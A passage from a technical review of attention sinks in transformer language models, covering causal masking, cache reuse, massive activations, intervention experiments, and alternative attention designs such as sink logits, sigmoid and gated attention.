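The same reasoning extends to any shared opening. The state at position i depends only on tokens 0 to i, so if two texts agree on their first n tokens, their states agree at the first n positions. Take the prompts "The bank raised interest rates" and "The bank of the river flooded", and suppose that each word is one token:

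| Position | First prompt | Second prompt | Cached keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | BOS | Identical |
| 1 | The | The | Identical |
| 2 | bank | bank | Identical |
| 3 | raised | of | Different |
| 4 | interest | the | Different |
| 5 | rates | river | Different |

Even "bank" has the same keys and values in both prompts, although it refers to a company in one and a strip of land in the other. The model can distinguish the two meanings only at later positions. At position 5, a sink head might give BOS 95 per cent of its attention in one prompt and 60 per cent in the other. That difference depends on the text through the query at position 5 and the other tokens' keys, while BOS has the same key and value in both prompts.

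The constant opening is longer in chat models. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, a conversation with a system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) begins with BOS, a marker that opens a header, the word "system" and a marker that closes the header. These four tokens are the same in every such conversation. The operator's instructions come next, and if all users of a product get the same instructions, the constant opening continues until the first token that differs between users.

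In the Vicuna chat models, Liu and colleagues found that every token with extreme activations that drew heavy attention was in the fixed system prompt, which is only 34 tokens long for one of these models. The later of these tokens could have collected information from earlier ones, but that information would be the same for every user.

Companies that serve language models rely on this property to save computation. OpenAI stores the keys and values of a prompt's opening and reuses them for a later request only if the whole opening matches. The open-source server vLLM identifies each stored block by the tokens in it and before it (*Automatic Prefix Caching*), so the tokens after a block don't affect whether it can be reused.

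In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) tested this kind of reuse on 700 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The model either processed the paragraphs and question together or used a cache computed from the paragraphs before the question was added. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B gave identical outputs in both conditions for every question. If later text could influence earlier cache entries, some outputs should have changed.

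### Models without a BOS token

The Qwen models don't add BOS, so the token at position 0 can differ between texts. The state at that position depends only on this token, so two texts that begin with "The" have identical states there, however much they differ afterwards. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the state can carry at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2).

Those few bits may still correlate with the rest of the text. A text that starts with "import" is more likely to be program code than a recipe, so a probe at position 0 could separate the two better than chance. But the probe would be relying on how such texts usually begin. The state at position 0 would vary between texts without containing any information from outside the first token.

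Ruscio and colleagues tested whether the outputs of Qwen-2.5-3B's attention heads carry information about the first token's identity. They made 300 prompts that differed only in the first token and selected the 20 heads that attended to it most. They recorded what each head added to the residual stream at position 64 and found the direction along which that output varied most, its first principal component. They then measured how well the first token's identity predicted the output's value along that direction. Identity explained 91 per cent of the variance for one head in layer 5 and 86 per cent for another. When they shuffled the identities, the share explained was about zero.

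High scores were to be expected because the two heads gave position 0 at least 99.7 per cent of their attention, so each mostly copied a transformed version of the first token's state. The rest of the prompt never changed, so only the first token could make the outputs differ. The principal component also covered only 60 per cent of the variance in the first head's output and 34 per cent in the second's. A third head in layer 5 scored 17 per cent, and Ruscio and colleagues excluded the deeper heads because the regressions were numerically unstable.

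Ruscio and colleagues drew the first tokens from a frequency range of 1,000 to 20,000. If these numbers are ranks, the range contains about 19,000 tokens, and 300 draws would include only two or three repeats. The regression's only input was a label for each token, so it couldn't predict the output for a token missing from its training data. Scores as high as 91 per cent on held-out data therefore suggest that the draws came from a much smaller set than the description implies. The exact percentages deserve some caution, although the mask argument doesn't depend on them.

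Shi and colleagues compared the first token's state across inputs from several tasks in Qwen3-4B, which also lacks BOS. Once the spike had formed, the states pointed in nearly the same direction, which limits how much of the state the token's identity can account for. This is compatible with the result for head outputs in Qwen-2.5-3B, because explained variance is a share of whatever variation remains, however small. A head could write almost the same vector for every text, and the small differences could still identify the first token.

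In chat use, the first token usually doesn't carry even this much information about the text. As Pustovit notes, Qwen's chat template opens with a fixed marker followed by the word "system", so the first token is always the same, just as it would be with a BOS token.

### What the topic probes can and can't show

Ruscio and colleagues also tested whether sinks hold information about the subject of a text. They took 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, divided equally among four topics. For each layer and position, they trained a linear probe to predict the topic and scored it on held-out passages. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They compared these scores with the average attention that the position received from its strongest head:

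| Position | Attention from strongest head | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest sinks, Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.95 to 0.99 | 21.9% |
| Best-decoded positions, Mistral 7B | 0.003 to 0.006 | 39.5 to 41.5% |
| BOS at position 0, Llama-3.2-1B | Not given | 31% |
| BOS at position 0, Mistral 7B | 0.27 | 34% |

They conclude from the first two rows that sinks carry no decodable content. This is correct for a constant BOS, but the probe adds nothing to the proof. The classifier receives the same vector for all 64 passages, so it cannot tell them apart. It would also fail in a model that stored a full summary of the text at some later sink.

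The two BOS rows are more useful as a measure of noise. The state at BOS contains no information about the topic, yet the reported accuracies are 31 and 34 per cent, so scores in the low thirties can arise without any content. The best score in the table, 41.5 per cent, is only about five passages out of 64 above the BOS score in the same model.

That best score is also weaker evidence because it was picked from many. A classifier that guesses gets 16 of the 64 passages right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A score of 41.5 per cent means roughly 27 right, which guessing would rarely produce at a single position chosen in advance. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 256 positions in each, which gives 8,192 combinations to choose from. If the search covered all of them, guessing alone would probably produce several scores this high.

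The 21.9 per cent score corresponds to 14 passages, so it is indistinguishable from chance. It also comes from a different model than the high scores. A fairer test would compare sinks with ordinary positions in the same model and layer, over thousands of passages, and would use sinks that can attend to earlier text. Ruscio and colleagues tested one condition of this kind, moving BOS to position 8. Accuracy was 37 per cent in the Llama model and 34 per cent in Mistral, which is too close to the scores for a constant BOS to support a conclusion either way.

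### Written once, read many times

Cached entries never change once written, at sinks or elsewhere, so a model cannot use them as scratch storage. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever".

Suppose a text lists three payments of 12, 30 and 8 pounds. An ordinary program would keep the running total in one variable and overwrite 12 with 42 and then with 50. A causal language model can add entries to its cache but can't change earlier ones. If it computes running totals at all, it has to put each new one at a new position, and later tokens must attend to the most recent. A sink's entries can't be changed either, so it fails the test of rewriting wherever it is in the text.

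In a bidirectional model, the first token can attend to the text that follows it. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) points out that a new token in such a model changes the keys and values at every position, so exact caching doesn't work.

People can still change the cache from outside the model. Pustovit computed cached values for examples of careful and careless code, took the difference, and added twice that to the cached values of a fresh prompt. Qwen3-8B's average score for defensive coding rose from 0.60 to 1.93 on a scale of 0 to 9. Later tokens respond to altered values in the cache, so the causal mask is what prevents the model from updating its own entries.

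The mask doesn't prevent later positions from storing information about the text before them. A full stop at position 200 can attend to 200 earlier tokens in every layer, and its keys and values could hold a compressed version of their content. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one interpretation of sinks as a staging area, where the model stores information for later use. The mask rules out a staging area at position 0, but not at a later delimiter.

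### How a constant can help with position

A constant at position 0 can still be useful for working out where in the text a token is. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that a causal transformer can recover absolute positions in this way even if it has no position encoding. In their construction, all keys are equal, so the t-th token, counting BOS as the first, gives each available token a weight of 1/t. The value vector has a 1 in one entry for BOS and a 0 there for every other token. The head's output is therefore

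(1/t) × 1 + (1/t) × 0 + … + (1/t) × 0 = 1/t

and the feed-forward block can convert 1/t into a position. The method works because BOS is constant. If its value changed with the text, a later token couldn't tell whether a smaller output meant a later position or a different text. The information about position arises when the later token computes its attention weights, and none of it is stored at BOS.

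This signal fades quickly, since 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 differ by only a millionth. A sink can extend its range. If BOS scores L points above every other token, and the others all score the same, its weight at the t-th token is

e^L / (e^L + t − 1)

which gives these values:

| t | L = 0 | L = 3 | L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.691 | 0.992 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.169 | 0.917 |
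| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.523 |

If the first token's score has no lead over the others, most of the change in its attention weight happens within the first ten tokens. If the lead is seven points, the weight hardly changes over those ten tokens but falls by almost 0.4 between the hundredth token and the thousandth. Several heads with different leads could together cover short and long distances. Real scores also depend on what the tokens mean, so the signal in a trained model would be noisier.

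The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Trained models do learn position somehow. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters without position encoding, and probes could read absolute position from the hidden states after the first few layers. They conjecture that causal attention lets the model estimate how many tokens precede each one. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points to another source, the similarity between the embeddings of nearby tokens.

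Most current language models use RoPE, in which attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens and not on their absolute positions. For the first token, however, the two are the same, because the distance from position i to position 0 is i. If R(−i) is the rotation for that distance, the score is

sᵢ₀ = qᵢᵀ R(−i) k₀ / √d

With a constant k₀, this score depends only on the query and its absolute position. In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) develop the related idea that BOS serves as a common origin for the model's internal coordinates. They also argue that the missing rotation at position 0 helps make the first token a sink. The experiment by Kiya and colleagues counts against that second claim, since rotating the first token's key hardly changed the sink in Llama 2 7B. The experiment didn't test whether the model uses the key to judge position.

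To estimate how much the first token contributes, Ruscio and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variance in attention scores absolute positions explain beyond what the distance between tokens explains. In Llama-3.2-3B, this extra share averaged 0.296 for the first five query positions, 0.080 for the next seven, and at most 0.016 from position 25 onwards. To separate the sources of the effect, they removed the causal mask, which left 0.115 for the first five positions. Replacing the BOS embedding with that of a random token then reduced it to 0.068, a drop of about 40 per cent.

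That figure is hard to apply to normal operation. Without the mask, the first token can attend to the whole text, so its state is no longer constant. The model was also never trained without the mask. A test with the mask in place gave a weaker result. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the 52 heads that attended most to the first token reduced the average effect of absolute position by 8 per cent, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17 per cent. If those heads were the model's main source of information about position, switching them off should have caused the larger reduction.

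## What happens when a sink is removed, frozen or replaced by a constant?

Switching off the heads that read the first token tests whether the model uses that token to judge position. A broader test changes what the token contributes and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Replacing the contribution with a constant should harm predictions if the position stores information specific to the input, whereas a suitable constant should work as well as the original if the position acts like a bias.

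### Why the substitute matters

An invented example shows what different substitutes reveal. Suppose a head gives a sink 90 per cent of its attention, and consider one entry of the sink's value vector. If the sink is bias-like, the entry is 2 for every text. If it stores the language of the text, the entry might be 1 for English and 3 for French, which also averages 2. The sink then adds these amounts to the head's output:

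| | Bias-like sink | Storage, English text | Storage, French text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Value set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value set to its average | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Zeroing changes the output in every column, whereas the average leaves the bias-like sink unchanged and erases only the difference between English and French.

Deleting a sink is more disruptive than zeroing its value because deletion also removes its key. The attention weights on the other tokens then grow, and in this example the head adds their values at ten times the usual strength.

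### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

Xiao and colleagues saw streaming models collapse after this kind of deletion. They gave Llama 2 13B a book of 65,000 tokens and a cache with room for 1,024. When the cache held only the most recent 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 5,158, about the uncertainty of choosing among 5,158 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 5.40 when the cache held the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020.

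Losing the content of the first four tokens can't explain the collapse. Under the causal mask, those tokens hold information only about themselves, and four tokens from the opening of a book barely help predict a sentence 50,000 tokens later.

Xiao and colleagues then replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, which raised perplexity by less than 4 per cent, to 5.60. Four line breaks at the start have the same keys and values in every book, so this test replaces the opening with a constant. Line breaks are a favourable choice because some models turn them into spike tokens even in the middle of a text. In Llama 2 13B, however, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token, whichever token that was.

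A slower method discards the opening of the text and, for each new token, recomputes all the keys and values from the most recent stretch, as if the text began there. Perplexity is then nearly the same as with the original first tokens kept in the cache, presumably because the first token of each stretch becomes a new sink. Dropping the oldest cache entries without recomputing the rest doesn't have this effect, because the oldest remaining entry still has the key and value that the model computed for it in mid-text.

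StreamingLLM, the method Xiao and colleagues propose, keeps a few initial tokens in the cache along with the recent ones. It numbers positions by their place in the cache, not in the original text. With four initial tokens, it ran stably over four million tokens. The next table gives perplexity on books for different numbers of initial tokens. The total cache size was 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 7B and 2,048 for the other models.

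| Model | None | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Keeping one initial token was enough to prevent the collapse in three of the four models. Deleting the initial tokens did much less damage in Falcon and Pythia than in Llama, so it does not make every model collapse. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models learn to rely on several initial tokens when their training texts don't begin in a consistent way.

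To test that suggestion, they trained models with 160 million parameters, one with a learned sink token at the start of every training sample. That token is the same for every text, so it can't store anything about a particular one. This model had a perplexity of 18.01 with only the sink token and recent text in its cache. The standard model had a perplexity of 18.49 when its cache kept the first token along with recent text, and 18.05 when it kept the first four.

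Removing the sink token from the model that had a dedicated one raised perplexity to 1,235, whereas removing the first tokens from the standard model raised it only to 27.87. Losing the sink token did far more damage even though that token certainly holds no information about the text. The damage from deleting a position therefore shows how much the model depends on that position, but not whether the position stores anything.

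### Setting massive activations to zero or to their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues made the comparison between zero and the average directly. They ran two Llama 2 models up to the layer where massive activations first appear, overwrote those few values, and let the computation continue. The averages came from 100 other texts. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and mean accuracy on five standard language tests:

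| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four very large values in a hidden-state matrix destroyed the 7B model's ability to predict text, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. Replacing the large values with their averages worked as well as keeping the originals, so the model depends on these values being large but not on their variation from text to text.

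The largest activation in the 7B model averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0. That deviation is only 5.5 per cent of the average but hundreds of times the size of a typical activation, so it could in principle have carried some information about the text. Removing this variation did not measurably harm performance.

The experiment overwrote only the massive values and left the thousands of other channels in each spike token unchanged, which limits what it shows about sinks after the first token. The causal mask prevents the first token's channels from holding anything about later text. But Llama 2 7B also has a spike at the first full stop or line break, and that token can attend to everything before it. If its other channels held a summary of the sentence, the summary would have survived the intervention. A stricter test would freeze the complete hidden state, as Sun, Chen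 and colleagues did for the registers of an image model.

Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide rare uses. Suppose the substitution made the correct token ten times less likely at one position in every 10,000. Perplexity would rise only from 5.470 to about 5.471, which would not show up in the table.

In a different analysis, which bears on the whole value vector, Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output in Llama 2 7B into the part from spike tokens and the part from all other tokens. For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the spike tokens were "Summer" and the first full stop. Together they added nearly the same vector to every later token, and the pattern was very similar for other inputs. Either token is therefore unlikely to carry a large component specific to the text. They compared the patterns by eye, though, and could have missed a small one.

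### Some models do not need the large values

Llama 2 turned out to be an extreme case. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the intervention on a wider range of models, this time with BOS in front of each text. A selection of their perplexities on Wikipedia text shows how much the models differ:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
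|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Zeroing massive activations makes some models collapse completely and has no effect on others, even within the same family. Replacing them with their average has the same effect in every row. The evidence therefore supports the claim that massive activations act like biases much better than the claim that they are indispensable.

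Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would perform worse when the activations were set to zero. They noticed a weak tendency for the damage to be greatest in models whose activations rise abruptly in the early layers and stay level until the end, such as Llama 2 7B. In Falcon 2 11B, where zeroing did little harm, the activations rise in several steps.

The method may account for part of this tendency. The intervention zeroes the activations only once, at the layer where they first appear. If later blocks add more to the same channels, they could restore much of what the intervention removed, and the model would seem not to need the large values. Zeroing the channels again after each later block would show whether these models can work without large values.

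### Giving each head a constant of its own

If a model turns tokens into sinks because it needs a constant, supplying one should make the conversion unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues tried this by giving each head of a small GPT-2 model an additional key k′ and value v′, both learned in training and the same for every text. With bᵢ = qᵢ · k′ / √d as the score of the additional key, the head's output becomes

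oᵢ = [ Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) vⱼ + exp(bᵢ) v′ ] / [ Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(bᵢ) ]

A GPT-2 model with an extra key k′ and value v′ in each attention head performed as well as the standard GPT-2 and had no massive activations. A version with an ordinary sink token at the start of the text still had them, at least in part because a token has to pass through the layers to produce its keys and values, while each head can use k′ and v′ directly.

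Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, separated the effects of the key and the value. They trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on five billion tokens. The table shows how many heads gave more than 30 per cent of their attention to the added constant or to the first text token:

| Addition | Sink on the addition | Sink on the first token | Validation loss |
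|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 74.1% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

The fourth row is the most informative. These heads sent much of their attention to a position whose value was zero, which adds nothing to the output, and the model predicted text just as well. Adding only a constant value changed very little. The first token was replaced by another position to attend to, whether or not that position added a vector to the output.

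Not every constant can replace a sink. When Gu and colleagues fixed the added value at a vector of length 20, only 1.5 per cent of heads still had a sink there, 25.9 per cent had one on the first token, and the loss was 3.71. A sink apparently has to have a small value vector, since a large one would dominate the head's output. Real sinks fit this pattern, as in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens.

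Gu and colleagues also replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random token from the vocabulary. That token then carried no useful information, yet the share of attention heads with a first-token sink rose from 18.2 to 27.0 per cent.

The models in these experiments had the alternative, or the random token, throughout training. The results show that a small model can be trained to perform equally well without a real token as its sink, but they don't show what a finished standard model stores at its sinks. Even if a standard model stored summaries at some full stops, a model with an added key might learn to store them elsewhere and reach the same loss.

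### Why an added constant does not always displace the first token

The same remedy worked less well in larger models. Owen and colleagues confirmed that an added key and value shrink the massive activations in GPT-2, but the modified model scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. In a Llama-style model with one billion parameters, the largest activation grew from 1,416 to 1,512, and average accuracy on downstream tests fell from 50.3 to 49.6 per cent.

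(The median activation rose from 0.8 to 3.1, so relative to the median the largest one did shrink, from about 1,770 times to about 490 times. Read strictly, the usual threshold of 1,000 would no longer count it as massive.)

In that model, attention was concentrated on the added constant from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to BOS. Owen and colleagues put BOS before every training document, so the heads could attend to either of two constants. This may partly explain why their result differs from Gu and colleagues' result, but model size, data and training length differ too. When the added key and value were combined with a method that rescales the weights during training, the largest activation fell to 158 and accuracy rose to 52.0 per cent, but attention remained concentrated.

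A simpler alternative is the learned sink logit of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. (A logit is a score before the softmax.) As Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe it, each head has one additional learned score that competes with the real tokens. Writing that score as b, the attention weights are

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [ exp(b) + Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ) ]

The logit has no value vector, so attention to it adds nothing to the output, and the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. For example, if the logit is b = 4 and five real tokens all score 0, those tokens get a total weight of 5 / (e⁴ + 5) ≈ 0.084.

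Lai and colleagues at MiniMax tested this logit in a ten-billion-parameter pilot model. In some heads it absorbed most of the attention that would otherwise have gone to a sink, but in others it received little and the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity on texts from agent tasks did not consistently improve, so they left the logit out of their final design.

That design could also make the first token irrelevant. For each query, a learned selector picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and the model attends only to those blocks. The selector doesn't have to include the first block, but it learned to give that block a high probability in all layers and heads.

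The alternatives differ in how their score arises and in what they add to the output:

| Alternative | Score | Value | Result for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added 1 in the softmax denominator (Xiao and colleagues, 160M) | Always 0 | Zero | Still needed |
| Learned sink logit (Lai and colleagues, 10B) | Same for every query | Zero | Still a sink in some heads |
| Learned key (Gu and colleagues, 60M) | Depends on the query | Zero | No sink |
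| Learned key and value (Gu and colleagues, 60M) | Depends on the query | Learned | Almost no sink |
| Learned key and value (Owen and colleagues, 1B) | Depends on the query | Learned | BOS a sink again after layer 6 |

The first row is a sink logit with b fixed at 0. With this change, the 160-million-parameter model of Xiao and colleagues had a perplexity of 19.90 when the cache kept the first token, 18.01 when it kept the first four, and 29,214 when it kept none of them. The model therefore still depended heavily on its first tokens.

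The first four rows suggest that an alternative works better when its score can change with the query, as a real token's score can. The last row doesn't fit this pattern, and no two research groups trained comparable models. Training the same large model once with each alternative would separate the effect of the score from the effect of scale. In any case, a first token that remains a sink alongside an added constant still can't hold information about later text.

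### Letting a head produce a small output

Other designs remove the requirement that attention weights sum to one, which creates the surplus attention. In sigmoid attention, each token's weight is 1 / (1 + exp(−sᵢⱼ)), which depends only on that token's score, so a head can give every token a weight near zero.

Gu and colleagues found almost no sinks in models of this kind. To compare them with ordinary models, they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one when measuring sinks, but not when running the model:

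| Attention | Parameters | Sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60M | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 60M | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, rescaled to sum to one | 60M | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Softmax | 1B | 45.1% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid | 1B | 2.5% | 3.10 |

In the third row, forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to one during normal operation brought the sink back, so the sink in these models depends on that sum and not on the exponential function in the softmax. Without this constraint, the sigmoid models had no sink and no massive activations. At one billion parameters, their loss was slightly worse than with softmax.

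Gated attention keeps the softmax and scales the result. A gate computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the current token's normalised hidden state x and multiplies the head's output by them:

oᵢ′ = σ(W_g xᵢ) ⊙ oᵢ

Here W_g is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. Qiu and colleagues tested the gate in 2025 on a model with 15 billion parameters, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) repeats their main figures. With the gate, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate with one score shared by all heads also reduced the activations, but the first token kept 30.1 per cent of the attention.

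The gated model did better on long texts. On RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, it scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the model without a gate. If the model needed the first-token sink to store information for long texts, losing the sink should have lowered the score. But the gate changes more than the sink, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the sink's absence.

The 2026 study tried to reproduce the effect in models of about one million parameters, training each design three times from different random starting points. The first token received an average of 31.6 per cent of the attention without a gate and 26.1 per cent with one. But the three runs without a gate ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 per cent, so the 5.5-point difference is inconclusive, as the study reports. The largest activation did fall with a gate, from 74.9 to 36.2.

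Short training is a plausible reason for the weak effect. The average gate value was 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in the large model of Qiu and colleagues. A head whose gate stays mostly open still needs a sink. The weak effect is therefore a reason not to expect the full effect in every gated model, but it is hardly evidence against the result at 15 billion parameters.

In the small models, a change in training also removed most of the sink without changing the architecture. The models had to find a value hidden in a sequence. When training scored their predictions at every position, the first token received 31.6 per cent of the attention. When it scored only the final answer, the first token received 4.9 per cent. Accuracy was similar, at 32.0 and 33.3 per cent respectively, so the sink did not appear to help retrieval. This is weak evidence, however, because picking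 any value that appears in the sequence would be right 25 per cent of the time, and the models did only slightly better.

### Sink tokens in text diffusion models

The causal mask argument doesn't apply to text diffusion models. These models start from a sequence of blank placeholders, predict all the missing tokens in parallel, fill some of them in, and repeat. Their attention is bidirectional, so any position, including a sink, can collect information from the whole text.

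*One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied sinks in two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. The sinks changed position between steps, often moving to placeholders. They had short value vectors, as the first token does in causal models. In LLaDA, the average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens.

Zhang and colleagues then trained diffusion models with an additional sink token that could attend only to itself, while all other tokens could attend to it. This recreates the situation of the first token under a causal mask, so the token's state is the same for every text. In a further version, they also set its value vector to zero in every layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models of half a billion parameters that started from the weights of an ordinary language model:

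| Test | No sink token | Sink token | Sink token with zero value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 44.70 | 55.47 | 55.68 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 27.13 | 32.17 | 32.94 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 31.29 | 33.79 | 32.87 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 35.21 | 48.91 | 48.81 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 55.28 | 63.44 | 64.09 |

The zero version did about as well as the other, so the improvement can't come from content in the sink token. The token only takes attention away from the other positions, as a learned key with a zero value does in the models of Gu and colleagues. Placing the token at the end of the text worked about as well as placing it at the front, and using two or four tokens didn't clearly improve results further.

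The benefit was smaller at 1.5 billion parameters. HellaSwag accuracy rose from 59.50 to 61.31 per cent, while scores on two of the eight tests fell very slightly. At that size, gated attention lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 66.58 to 51.10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that adding new parameters to a model with pretrained weights disturbs its training. In a smaller model trained from scratch, the gate raised LAMBADA accuracy from 29.26 to 42.27 per cent, which fits that explanation.

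The fact that an empty sink is useful doesn't show that the original, moving sinks were empty. Every other token in these models can still gather information from the whole text, so the model could store a summary elsewhere. A more direct test of storage would compare the isolated sink token with an otherwise identical token that can attend to everything. If the second token improved predictions, and replacing its state with an average removed the improvement, the model would be using that token to hold information about the text.

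## What do attention sinks do for a language model?

If even an empty sink can improve a model, sinks must be useful for something other than storage. Researchers have proposed four main explanations of what they do, and splitting a head's output into two parts makes them easier to compare. If a head gives the sink a share a of its attention, its output is

o = a v₁ + (1 − a) w

where v₁ is the sink's value vector and w is the weighted average of the other tokens' values, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. The sink adds a v₁ and shrinks everything else by the factor 1 − a. When the sink is a constant BOS token, v₁ never changes, but a still varies from one token to the next.

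### Switching a head off

The oldest explanation is that attending to a sink is a "no-op", as Clark and colleagues suggested for BERT's separator tokens. When a head's function does not apply, the head puts nearly all its attention on the first token (a is close to 1). Because that token's value vector v₁ is short, the head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced this behaviour in a toy task called Bigram-Backcopy, with a vocabulary of 64 characters. After most characters, the next one is drawn from a fixed table of probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character copies the one before the trigger, so "ht" is followed by "h".

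A transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward block learned to split the task between the two. The feed-forward block handled the table, which requires only the current character, and the head did the copying. At trigger characters the head attended to the preceding character, and at all others it attended mostly to BOS, which had the shortest value vector in the sequence. Setting the head's output to zero ruined the copying but didn't affect the other predictions.

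Trained language models have heads of the same kind. In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found a head in layer 16 that attends to the first token throughout Wikipedia text but to many different tokens in program code. Zeroing its output clearly increased the loss on code but hardly changed it on Wikipedia. Barbero and colleagues describe a simpler head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, which responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS has the shortest.

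Heavy attention to BOS and its short value vector reinforce each other during training. The short value makes BOS a harmless target for unneeded attention, so training raises its attention score, and the heavier attention in turn leads training to shrink the value further. Checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, fit this account. In layer 24, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly to over 90 per cent, and their value vectors shrank between training steps 10,000 and 100,000.

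In the same layer, the first token's score was nearly the same for 128 different final tokens. The sink then works like a fixed threshold, and a head becomes active when the query's score with another key exceeds it. The query and the other keys determine when the head acts, so the sink doesn't need to store that information.

### A task that softmax attention cannot solve without a sink

These examples show that models use sinks as no-ops, but not that they must. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that they must for one task. Each sequence contains BOS, one trigger token and ordinary tokens with random content. The model must output the average of all tokens so far except BOS when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

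The proof for a single attention layer works by contradiction:

1. BOS can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, and the output there must be zero. The value of BOS is therefore close to zero and can't cancel anything.
2. Suppose the model gives an ordinary token a substantial weight at a position where the output must be zero. The value of that token must then be close to zero too.
3. If this happens with more than negligible probability, there are two tokens with clearly different content whose values are both close to zero.
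4. Put each of them in front of the trigger. The correct averages differ, but the model's outputs can't differ in the way they should.

A model with a small enough error must therefore, with high probability, give BOS nearly all of its attention at every non-trigger position. BOS is the same for every input in this task, so the sink holds no information about the input. Ran-Milo also constructs a sink-free solution with ReLU attention, where weights can be zero and don't have to sum to one.

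For a model with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention. The theorem also covers only attention layers, without the residual connections and feed-forward blocks of a real transformer, although the multi-layer experiments did include residual connections. A feed-forward block might cancel an unwanted output, so the proof doesn't show that every language model needs sinks.

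### Limiting how far information spreads

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks by looking at the whole network rather than a single head. Attention averages information from different tokens, and over many layers this can make the tokens' states so similar that the model can hardly tell them apart. They call this over-mixing and argue that sinks slow it down.

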